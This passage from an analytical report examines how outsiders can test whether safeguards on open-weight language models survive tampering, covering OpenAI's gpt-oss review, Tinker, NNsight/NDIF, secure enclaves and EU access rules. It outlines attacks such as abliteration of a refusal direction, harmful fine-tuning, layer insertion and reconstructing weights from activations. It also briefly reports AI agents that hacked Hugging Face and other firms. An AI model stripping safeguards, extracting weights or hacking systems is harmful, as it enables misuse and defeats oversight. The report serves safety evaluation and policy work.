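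OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. The draft's preliminary results came from an attack on o4-mini, so the reviewers assessed the plan for gpt-oss without seeing its results. They advised on the attack but did not run their own.

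The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as urgent. It added the training exercises on laboratory protocols, built a new troubleshooting test from procedures not available online, and reported refusals separately from lack of ability. It also corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and reran all the models. ProtocolQA was especially important because it was the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI had been using on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

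OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations:

- One reviewer wanted every test to let the model generate several candidates and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain.
- Another suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.
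- The third was to measure how much an attacker could gain by using an open model for the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would show little.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. By its own count, OpenAI implemented eight and partly addressed a ninth, which asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. This is a serious gap, because it is hard to check a claim that a model stays below a threshold that nobody outside the company knows.

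METR's remit was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also excluded attackers with more resources than the one in the paper; METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one passage about the confidential draft, but it says its conclusions did not change.

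### The developer as its own attacker

Few outside testers could have matched OpenAI's resources. Its staff had unrestricted access to the model, the training system that produced it, private biology data and a version of o3 without refusals. When the main attack brought little improvement on cybersecurity tasks, they could also try alternatives, none of which added more than four percentage points. A failed attack by a team this strong is much better evidence of what ordinary attackers can do than a failed attack by a small research group would be.

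However, while preparing to release the model, OpenAI chose the attack, most of the tests and the threshold, and then judged the result. A developer in this position can make mistakes in good faith, as the developers of RepNoise and TAR did.

A rival or a university group could not repeat the attack before the release either, since only OpenAI had the weights. They can try now, but a worrying result would come too late to recall the model. Casper and colleagues report more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI also sensibly kept the fine-tuned models private and described its procedure only in outline, to avoid helping attackers. As a result, anyone who wants to check the result has to build most of the attack again.

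The test also covers only the methods available in mid-2025, while the weights will stay in circulation for years. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability because their training data was fairly small and had gaps, their tools were simple, and they did not train the model on the documents that the filter had removed. A future attacker could improve on all of these, perhaps with help from newer models.

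### How common such tests are

OpenAI holds that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Few developers report doing this. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Phi-4 and GLM-4.5. Six of the ten described some safety-related selection of training data, but gpt-oss was the only one with a reported tampering test. They also found no reported tampering tests for several image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes.

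The survey records what developers disclosed, and Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have run tests they didn't mention. The survey ends in October 2025, so it can't show whether reporting improved in 2026.

None of the ten reports, including the one for gpt-oss, mentioned tamper-resistant training. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, also lists gpt-oss, Gemma, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3 as released without tamper-resistant safeguards. Casper and colleagues say part of the problem is that private companies currently gain little from developing such safeguards for open models.

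## Remote fine-tuning and inspection services

OpenAI could attack gpt-oss before its release because it held the weights, while METR and the other reviewers could only comment on the plan. A company could narrow this gap by letting outsiders run attacks on its computers. If the company faithfully carries out an attack that a tester specifies, the tester learns as much as they would by running it on a downloaded copy, because the result doesn't depend on who owns the machine.

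### The same attack on someone else's computer

In the notation of the first section, a tester wants to know H(a(θ)), the hazardous ability left after an attack a on the weights θ. That is a test score, and the tester can have it without having θ. Let S be the set of attacks a service is able and willing to run. The worst result a tester could find there is

max over a in S of H(a(θ)).

A tester loses nothing by working remotely if the service allows every change in the threat model. Otherwise, a safeguard could survive every change the service allows and still fail after release.

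A service that lets users run any computation on the weights can't protect them, because a user could run a program that prints them. The operator therefore has to restrict either the operations users can run or the results they receive. The tester also has to trust the operator to run the attack as requested and on the right model.

It is also hard to list in advance every operation an attack might need. SpecDef, the defence that makes ordinary training break down, failed when attackers inserted extra layers into the model. Someone designing a testing service before that attack existed would probably not have included a command for adding layers.

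### What researchers told Bucknall and Trager

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) looked for the least access outside researchers need for their work, which they call "minimally sufficient access". They divided access into five kinds: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and background information and material such as training data or related versions of the model. They recorded which kinds 66 AI safety papers had used and interviewed 12 researchers.

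They concluded that robustness research, including work on adversarial attacks, depends heavily on fine-tuning and reading gradients. Only seven of the 66 papers were in this category, so the evidence is thin, but the later attacks on RepNoise and TAR fit the conclusion well. Research evaluating a model's behaviour needed much less access and mostly managed with sampling.

Eight of the interviewees complained that they didn't know exactly which model they were using, how the company had trained it, or what algorithm a fine-tuning service ran. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned that the model had received no such training. A tamper test could easily go wrong in a similar way. If an attack fails and the tester doesn't know the learning rate, they can't tell whether the safeguard or a poor setting stopped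 it.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build a research interface with stable model versions, output probabilities, more background information, related versions of each model, and at least basic fine-tuning. Trusted researchers could get more flexible fine-tuning. The interface would not let anyone read or change a model's internals, because these are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature.

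This leaves out too much for tamper testing. It excludes gradients, which Bucknall and Trager themselves list as important for robustness research, and it rules out abliteration. The omission was easier to defend in 2023, before researchers had used activation edits to recover "unlearned" biology knowledge and bypass SEAM.

### Services that take data and return a model

In an ordinary fine-tuning service, a customer uploads a file of example conversations. The company checks the file, trains a copy of the model or a small adapter on it, and gives the customer a private version to send prompts to. The customer may be able to adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes through the data, but the company chooses the loss, the optimiser and the parameters that change. *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, teaching material from the University of Virginia, contrasts this kind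 of "black-box" upload with Tinker, the service described next.

A tester can still use such a service to disprove a claim that a model has lost certain knowledge, by showing that fine-tuning on harmless examples brings it back. However, as the TAR retests showed, a failed attack is weak evidence that a safeguard works when the tester can't change the training method.

### Tinker and control over each training step

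Tinker, a service from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines, became generally available in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The overview page of its documentation, Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, explains how the work is divided. The user writes a training program that runs on an ordinary computer, and the company's servers do the heavy computation. The program is built from a few basic operations:

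- **Forward and backward pass:** the server runs the model on the user's examples, measures the loss and computes the gradients.
- **Optimiser step:** the server uses those gradients to change the weights being trained.
- **Sampling:** the model answers the user's prompts.
- **Saving and loading:** the server stores a copy of the trained weights, which the user can return to later.

Because the program requests each step separately, the user can present the examples in any order, change the learning rate between steps and question the model at any point. In late November 2026, the reference page for these calls, Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, listed two optimisers, AdamW and Dimuon. If the operator loaded the defended model, a tester could try the changes that broke TAR, including new data orders and a gentler start to training. They could also save copies of the model throughout a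 long attack, as Zloczower and colleagues did. Those attacks all used LoRA, the only kind of training Tinker provides.

Users can write their own loss function, but it can depend only on the probabilities that the model gives to tokens the user specifies. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how this works without sending the user's code to the server. Let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be the logarithms of those probabilities, and let L be the user's loss. By the chain rule,

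∇L = g₁∇ℓ₁ + … + gₙ∇ℓₙ, where gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ.

The server computes the ℓ values and sends them to the user's computer, which calculates the g values and returns them. The server then runs the model again with the simpler loss g₁ℓ₁ + … + gₙℓₙ, holding the g values fixed. This loss has exactly the same gradient as the user's loss. For example, if the user's loss is ℓ² and ℓ is currently −2, then g is −4, and both losses have the gradient −4∇ℓ. The extra pass makes each step take 1.5 times as much computation and up to three times as long.

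This is enough for most fine-tuning attacks, which train a model to produce certain text. It would not let a tester write a loss that acts on activations, such as one that undoes RMU by restoring them to their values before unlearning.

The tester sees the loss at each step, the token probabilities and any text the model writes. It is less clear whether they see the gradients for individual weights. The reference page lists gradients among the results of a backward pass, but its examples print only the loss and other summary measures. According to the explanation of custom losses, the server computes the weight gradients. Qi and colleagues needed the overall size of the gradient to explain why some attacks on TAR had failed.

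### What LoRA-only access leaves out

LoRA's added parameters form two thin matrices, B and A, whose product changes the effect of each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA.

The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 32, Tinker's default, has 262,144 weights, or about 1.6% as many. According to Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient*, users choose the rank, the random seed and which of three groups of layers to train. In late November 2026, LoRA was still the only method listed for starting a new training run.

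Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes a training server with very similar commands that offers full-weight training as well as LoRA. But LoRA is convenient for operators because many users' small adapters can share one copy of a large model, while full-weight training needs a separate copy for each run.

The restriction to LoRA may matter little for many safeguards. Thinking Machines believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses. The two methods did almost equal damage on average in *TamperBench*, and LoRA attacks broke TAR in its developers' tests. A tester with LoRA could therefore refute many claims of tamper resistance. But a defence might stop LoRA and still fail against full fine-tuning, so if LoRA attacks fail, someone still has to test the defence by training all the weights.

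Pruning is also missing. A low-rank adapter usually can't reproduce it, because the deleted weights are scattered through the matrix with no simple pattern.

Abliteration would fit in an adapter. The permanent edit described earlier can be rewritten as

(I − r̂r̂ᵀ)W = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW),

where r̂ is a single column and r̂ᵀW is a single row, so the change to each matrix has a rank of only 1. But Tinker's reference pages list no command for reading the activations that reveal the refusal direction, or for filling an adapter with numbers the user has calculated. The documented optimiser call also shows one learning rate for everything in training, so a tester could not set separate step sizes for queries and keys to imitate the rescaling of filtered models.

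Another limit is that Tinker fine-tunes open-weight models, which testers could download and attack directly if they had the hardware. Tinker also lets users download the weights they train. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that when Thinking Machines released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026, it put the weights on Hugging Face and offered fine-tuning on Tinker.

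The same design could serve a private model. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) bar customers from downloading the company's own models without its written agreement. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* presents fine-tuning services as a stage between chat access and open weights, in which the company can monitor users, keep some guardrails and withdraw access.

The release of Inkling would have been a good opportunity for Thinking Machines to let outsiders run their own fine-tuning attacks through Tinker, its existing fine-tuning service, without giving them the weights. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, and found no dangerous ability beyond that of existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, but Thinking Machines mentions fine-tuning only in its account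 of the internal test.

### Reading and changing activations with NNsight

Tinker gives users control over training but almost none over the model's internal states. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes a system for studying those states. Researchers use NNsight, a programming library, to write experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), supported by the US National Science Foundation, runs those experiments on large models that it hosts for many researchers at once.

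The library turns each experiment into an intervention graph, a list of operations with links showing where each one gets its input and sends its output. "Getters" take values from the model as it runs, and "setters" put new values back. In the paper's example, the researchers give Llama-3.1-8B the words "The truth is the" and set three neurons in a middle layer to 10. This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, producing a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The graph needs only a setter that writes 10 into the three neurons and a getter that saves the output.

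Abliteration takes a slightly longer graph:

1. A getter reads the activation h from a layer.
2. The graph removes the refusal direction from h, which gives h′.
3. A setter puts h′ in place of h, and the model carries on from there.
4. Another getter saves the answer.

NNsight records the user's code as a graph instead of running it immediately, and sends the graph to NDIF. The NDIF server carries out the operations at the right points in the model's computation and returns only the values that the user marked for saving. The graph can't contain a cycle, so a setter can't change an early layer using a value that depends on that change.

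NDIF can share one copy of a model among many users because each graph affects only its own run. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run any code they like. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this unsafe for shared use, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy of the model. An operator that wants to serve many outside testers cheaply therefore has a reason to limit what testers can run.

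The paper's account of NNsight covers gradients, changes to weights and whole training loops, and a post on a PyTorch developers' forum, *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, adds that users can insert LoRA adapters into a model running remotely. However, NDIF may not run every experiment that can be written in NNsight. Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability* states that gradients are not available in remote runs. It is an unofficial guide and a weak source, but anyone planning a fine-tuning attack on NDIF should check this first. Users also work on a copy of the parameters and can't permanently change the hosted model, so a long attack would have to fit into one request or carry its trained parameters from one request to the next.

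Like Tinker, NDIF hosts only open-weight models. For now, it mainly helps testers by providing hardware, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory just to run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could use the same system for private models and keep the parameters secret.

The three designs give a tester different kinds of control.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning service | Tinker | NNsight with NDIF |
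|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Tester chooses, and the company screens it | Tester chooses, within the company's rules | Tester chooses |
| Loss | Company chooses | Tester writes it, using token probabilities | Tester writes it, if NDIF accepts gradients |
| Optimiser | Company chooses | Tester picks one of two and sets the learning rate at each step | Tester writes it, if NDIF accepts training |
| Trainable parameters | Company chooses | Tester picks the adapter's rank and layer groups | Tester chooses, on a temporary copy |
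| Number of runs | Tester chooses and pays for each | Tester chooses and pays for the computing | Tester chooses, on shared machines |
| What the tester sees | The finished model's answers | Loss, token probabilities, answers and saved copies | Any internal value the tester asks to save |

A tester who could use Tinker and NNsight on the same defended model could run most of the attacks described so far. NNsight can in principle also express pruning, full-weight training and changes to the architecture, but the server would have to accept them. No service described here offers both kinds of access for a private model.

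### Who may train on harmful data

A company that sells fine-tuning to the public has good reason to reject training data that contains weapons instructions or teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. A tester needs that same data to find out whether a safeguard resists harmful fine-tuning. If the company screens out the data, the tester can't run the test. If the company stops screening, it has to trust the tester, because the service will then produce a model without safeguards for anyone who uses it.

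The usual definition of structured access itself conflicts with tamper testing. Bucknall and Trager quote the researcher Toby Shevlane, who wrote in 2022 that such access should stop users from getting around restrictions by "modifying or reproducing the system". Tamper testers deliberately try to get around restrictions by modifying the system. Researchers have also shown that screening fine-tuning data is imperfect, so a screen can block honest testers and still let some attackers through.

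Thinking Machines' rules could make safeguard testing awkward. Its service terms allow, but do not require, the company to review customers' data by automated or manual means, and they ban any use it considers harmful. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Inkling, forbids attempts to "circumvent, disable, or remove" the model's protective measures in order to produce prohibited content. This wording may allow someone to remove a safeguard purely for research, but testers usually have to request prohibited content to check whether the removal worked.

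A month later, the company invited research that seems to need such permission. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per project and suggests work on tamper-resistant training and on tests that use adversarial fine-tuning. Under Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), the company selects the participants, and its service terms still apply to work on Tinker. Participants need its written approval before they publish work that uses company materials or mentions the company. A grant holder who broke one of Inkling's safeguards would therefore need permission from Inkling's developer to publish that result.

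Testers can run some attacks without harmful data. Training on harmless text largely undid RMU and RepNoise, so a service that strictly screens training data might allow both attacks. But the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood training on Wikipedia text. The dispute about them concerns training on biology papers and hazardous questions, so a tester limited to harmless data could not have contributed to it.

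An operator could also keep the harmful material to itself by running the tester's attack on hazardous data it already holds and returning only the scores. Bucknall and Trager mention a similar proposal from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, in which auditors write their code using mock data and the company runs it on the real system. This approach greatly reduces the trust required, but a tester who received only the second TAR checkpoint's WMDP-Bio scores would not have known that the checkpoint wrote nonsense about basic biology.

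The risk of removing the screen also depends on whether the company plans to publish the model's weights. If it will publish them in a month, attackers will soon be able to train the model on anything, so letting a few testers do so early adds little danger. If the model will stay private, unscreened fine-tuning creates a danger that would not otherwise exist.

### What rich access gives away

Even an honest tester can receive more information than the operator meant to share. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can work out its weights approximately "without significant difficulty". Simple algebra shows why. Many parts of a language model multiply an input x by a weight matrix W to get an output y. If a user records enough inputs and outputs and arranges them as the columns of two matrices, X and Y, then

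Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this takes 4,096 independent pairs. The model produces one pair for every token it reads, so, ignoring rounding errors, a text of about 3,000 words could be enough. Repeating the calculation for each such layer would reveal much of the model.

Access short of full weights can also be valuable to a competitor. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees pointed out that tools for studying a model's internals inevitably reveal the number and size of its parts. Other developers can also train their own models on a model's ordinary answers. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase.

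An operator can reduce the leak by returning results instead of raw activations. For abliteration, the server could calculate the refusal direction, remove it and report only how many harmful requests the model then answered. Bucknall and Trager note that some experiments require changing a model's internals without seeing them. Returning only results would be enough to show that a safeguard fails, but it would make a successful defence harder to understand.

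## Outside evaluators working with full access in secured settings

Remote services protect a model's weights by limiting what users can do with them. A developer could instead let a few vetted testers do anything to the weights in a secured room and take only their results out. The testers could prune the model, retrain all of it or insert extra layers, as the attack on SpecDef requires. They could try every attack available to someone who had downloaded the model. If they failed to break a safeguard, that might still be less convincing than if everyone who could download the model had failed, because there would be fewer testers and they would have less time.

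### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the general case for this kind of access. It describes white-box auditors, who can read a model's weights and fine-tune it, and black-box auditors, who can only send prompts. It also defines "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters. This access supports every testing technique that white-box access does.

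Queries alone can't rule out a failure, and a developer who knows the queries in advance can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues add that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box attacks. For example, an attacker may estimate gradients from many outputs, or develop an attack on an open model and then try it on the closed one.

They also want auditors to see training code, data and internal test results. Working out a good fine-tuning set-up can take weeks or months, so a tester who starts with the developer's own can mount a strong attack much sooner. They suggest sharing the weights from before and after a developer tries to fix a fault, which would give tamper testers the undefended model they need for comparison.

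Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more cautious: they want black-box access as a minimum but consider access to the whole training pipeline often unnecessary. Black-box audits need fewer resources, expose no trade secrets and work the same way on every model. They propose deciding how much more access to grant by treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor states the claim, sets acceptable error rates and works out what evidence would settle it.

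Their method favours deep access when applied to tamper resistance. Queries can test a claim that a hiring program treats applicants equally, because the claim concerns the program's outputs. But to test a claim that a safeguard survives retraining, the auditor has to be able to retrain the model, because the claim concerns models that don't exist until someone retrains the original.

### Working on site or on a guarded machine

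The simplest arrangement is for testers to work at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Testers on site can work more flexibly than through an interface. The developer can borrow precautions from other industries, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists personnel screening, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and records of every file a visitor opens.

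Testers could also work remotely on a locked-down computer that the developer issues and monitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this option among others. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and their size makes them easier to guard than most secrets. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte. If the server sends out no more than 10 megabytes of results a day, stealing the whole model would take about 270 years. This limit doesn't protect secrets short enough for a tester to remember, such as the design of the network.

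In both arrangements, the developer can watch the testers. The logs that would show a theft of the weights also record the testers' attack, so the developer could train the model to resist that attack and little else. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments where the developer cannot observe or influence the tests.

Testers can also make security mistakes. OpenAI reported in 2026 that Irregular, a firm that tests its models' hacking abilities, had set up an environment that was supposed to be offline, but a configuration error let the models reach the internet. A mistake like this would be more serious with a model whose safeguards the testers had removed.

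### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave uses hardware to hide each side's secrets from the other. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how a developer and an evaluator can share one:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
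2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software it has loaded. Each party compares this with the fingerprint it expects before sending any data.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the test, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test only after both parties have approved the code, then releases the result they agreed on.

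Either party can black out parts of its code, provided the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. A tamper tester could in principle keep an attack secret this way. Both parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that it won't conspire with the company that runs the machine.

Trask and colleagues tried this in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller private models, on a single H100 chip. AVERI, an institute for independent AI evaluation, ran secret prompts from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own. An earlier pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five test items. The encryption itself adds less than 5% to the computing needed.

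In the 2026 pilot, Google could not rewrite all its software with open components, so AVERI agreed to run the test without being able to check all the code. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that verified the enclave's signature, so the evaluator had to trust the company under test more than the design intends.

Nobody in the pilot changed the weights, and retraining would be much harder to fit inside an enclave. Running a model usually takes about two bytes of memory per parameter, while ordinary training of all the weights takes about 16. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, enough to train a model with about five billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 200 of these chips working as one enclave, and Trask and colleagues list large encrypted clusters as future work. They also found that legal agreements and code review now take more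 effort than the computing. This is a particular problem for tamper testers, who change their code after almost every failed attempt and would need approval each time.

A remote tester may not know which model the operator really ran, and enclaves could help with this too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running benchmarks inside trusted hardware and publishing signed results in a public registry, so users can check that they are using the model that passed. The same kind of record could confirm that the model a developer releases is the one the testers attacked.

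### Access levels on paper and in practice

Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, including to versions without refusal training, and read the model's reasoning | Minimal information | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune on unfiltered data, change how the model samples its answers and see token probabilities | Substantial information | At least 20 business days |
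| AL3 | Also read and change activations, see gradients and fine-tune with a loss function of their own | Comprehensive information | More than 20 business days |

A tester with AL2 access could try ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but would need AL3 access to remove a refusal direction or to examine the gradients that explained TAR's apparent resistance. Even the definition of AL3 does not list changes to the model's architecture, such as adding the extra layers that defeat SpecDef.

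Companies have usually offered much less. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In that time, testers can find obvious faults but can rarely design a new attack or rerun one that failed. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send prompts, and deeper access was "highly limited". According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with white-box access.

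Trask and colleagues, writing ten months later, say that many evaluators get direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, but that this tends to require a deep relationship with the company. Their example is evaluators who work for the company. The two accounts are compatible if most of the people with access to the weights are insiders.

OpenAI has given outsiders more limited access by letting customers fine-tune some of its closed models on their own data. But there seems to be no public account of a developer letting outsiders control how a closed frontier model is retrained to test whether a tamper-resistant safeguard would hold.

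OpenAI didn't do this before releasing gpt-oss. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it asked outsiders to review its method instead, because attacks on that scale need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. The argument is reasonable when a test is meant to find the most dangerous version of a model anyone could make. It is much weaker when the test is meant to show whether a safeguard survives, because many of the attacks that broke published safeguards took little computing power.

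### What the European rules allow

The European Union's AI Act regulates companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and these companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code's examples of adequate access include activations, gradients and the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find qualified ones after reasonable efforts.

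The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, a company could meet the minimum with prompt access alone, and offering fine-tuning with a custom loss is optional. They acknowledge that others could interpret the Code differently. The Code encourages deep access but probably doesn't oblige a company to let outsiders retrain its model.

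The European Commission has stronger powers. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows its AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

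The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request, among other things, the weights, the hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Fine-tuning isn't listed, but an expert with an employee's access to the weights could do it. The regulation therefore seems to allow weight-level testing, as long as the access is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

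The Commission's first enforcement test, which Euronews reported in October in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns a different problem. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open that month. They may show how much access the Commission asks for in practice, but they won't necessarily involve retraining a model.

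### More attackers and more time

Even a company that permits every operation will admit only a few teams, while anyone can attack an open model. If each team works independently and has a 5% chance of finding a way through a safeguard, three teams have a 14% chance of at least one success, and 60 teams have a 95% chance. Real teams share ideas, so 60 of them would have a somewhat lower chance. The problem is greater if the company picks three teams with similar training, because they may all overlook the same attack. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) similarly favours outside reviewers because they bring different methods and can find blind spots.

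The developer could attract more teams by offering a prize for breaking the safeguard and admitting any group that passes a background check. It should also publish how many groups tried and how much computing power they used, because failed attempts support a claim of resistance only if they were serious.

Admitting more teams raises the risk of a leak. If each team had a 1% chance of causing a leak, 60 teams would have a 45% chance of causing at least one. At 0.1% per team, the risk falls to about 6%, so a large bounty makes sense only where the secured setting is very good at preventing leaks.

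Twenty business days is also short compared with the life of a released model. SEAM and the filtered models appeared in 2025, and the abliteration and rescaling attacks on them appeared in 2026. A four-week test would probably have missed both attacks.

Developers could keep a tested model available to outsiders for years and reopen the test whenever someone publishes a new kind of attack. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding, and a new attack would be a good reason for a certificate of tamper resistance to lapse. Storing an old model is cheap, but the company would have to maintain the hardware, software and staff to run it long after it stopped earning money. If the model is already public, users could learn of the problem from the lapsed certificate, but the lapse would not stop attackers.

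### An unchanged copy and the right to publish

Later testers need exactly the same model that the first testers used. Companies update their models often, and the two TAR checkpoints showed how much models made by the same method can differ. Charnock and colleagues call for stable access to old versions so that others can repeat a test and developers can't report only their best runs.

A trusted third party could keep sealed copies of the tested weights and the weights from before the safeguard was added, and give later testers access to both. Testers could then still get access if the company went bankrupt or changed its mind. But thieves would also have a second place to steal the weights from, and theft of the unprotected version would be more dangerous.

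Testers also have to be able to report what they find. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require testers to get its written approval before publishing, and treat even the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical assessments have appeared after such reviews. But if a company can block a report, readers can't tell whether the lack of a published report means that the safeguard held.

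A better contract would give the company a fixed period to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but no power to block publication of the evaluators' verdict or the list of attacks they tried. The risk of publishing depends on whether attackers have the weights. A description of how to remove a private model's safeguard is of little use to people who can't alter the model, unless an open model uses the same safeguard. If the company is about to release the weights, attackers could use the description as instructions. Companies that can't veto publication may also grant evaluators less access.

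### Who chooses and pays the testers

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and never makes payment depend on the results. Brundage and colleagues think this isn't enough, because an auditor may still fear losing future work or access after an unfavourable report. They cite Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other fields commonly limit the share of an auditing firm's income that can come from any one client to 10% or 15%, but this would be hard to meet with so few frontier AI companies. Many qualified people also own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and would require others on the team to disclose theirs.

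A government body could host the test, choose the testers and pay them. The Commission's rules partly provide for this. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert but doesn't choose who is appointed.

Government hosting has drawbacks besides its financial cost. If the host holds its own copy of the weights, it becomes another target for spies. It may also want to use the model, or to keep an embarrassing result secret on national security grounds. The Commission's experts must protect confidential information, so other researchers could have little to check even when an official test is independent of the company.

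### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing the weights would provide many of these missing conditions. Thousands of people could attack the model for as long as they liked, publish their findings without needing the developer's permission, and check each other's results on identical copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts a broader pool of evaluators, replication and realistic attacks among the benefits of open release. It also calls such releases "one-directional", because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back afterwards.

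There is a strong argument against using release as a test when the model could do serious harm. If outsiders break the safeguard in the third month after release, the developer learns that the release was a mistake, but attackers already have the model and may have found the same weakness first. A secured test is less likely to find the weakness, but the developer can still act on whatever it finds.

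Evaluators should test the model in a secured setting before any release. If they find no way to remove the safeguard, they should report the specific result, such as "six teams failed to remove the safeguard in eight weeks". Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the model could do without the safeguard.

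## Small open models as stand-ins for restricted ones

A secured test admits only a few teams. Most published research on tamper resistance avoids this limit by applying the safeguard to a small open model, often with seven or eight billion parameters, and publishing the weights for anyone to attack. Nobody has to release anything very dangerous. If the safeguard holds, a developer can use the same method on a much larger model and keep that model's weights private. The weak point is that a safeguard that holds on the small model may not hold on the large one.

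### What researchers do with open weights

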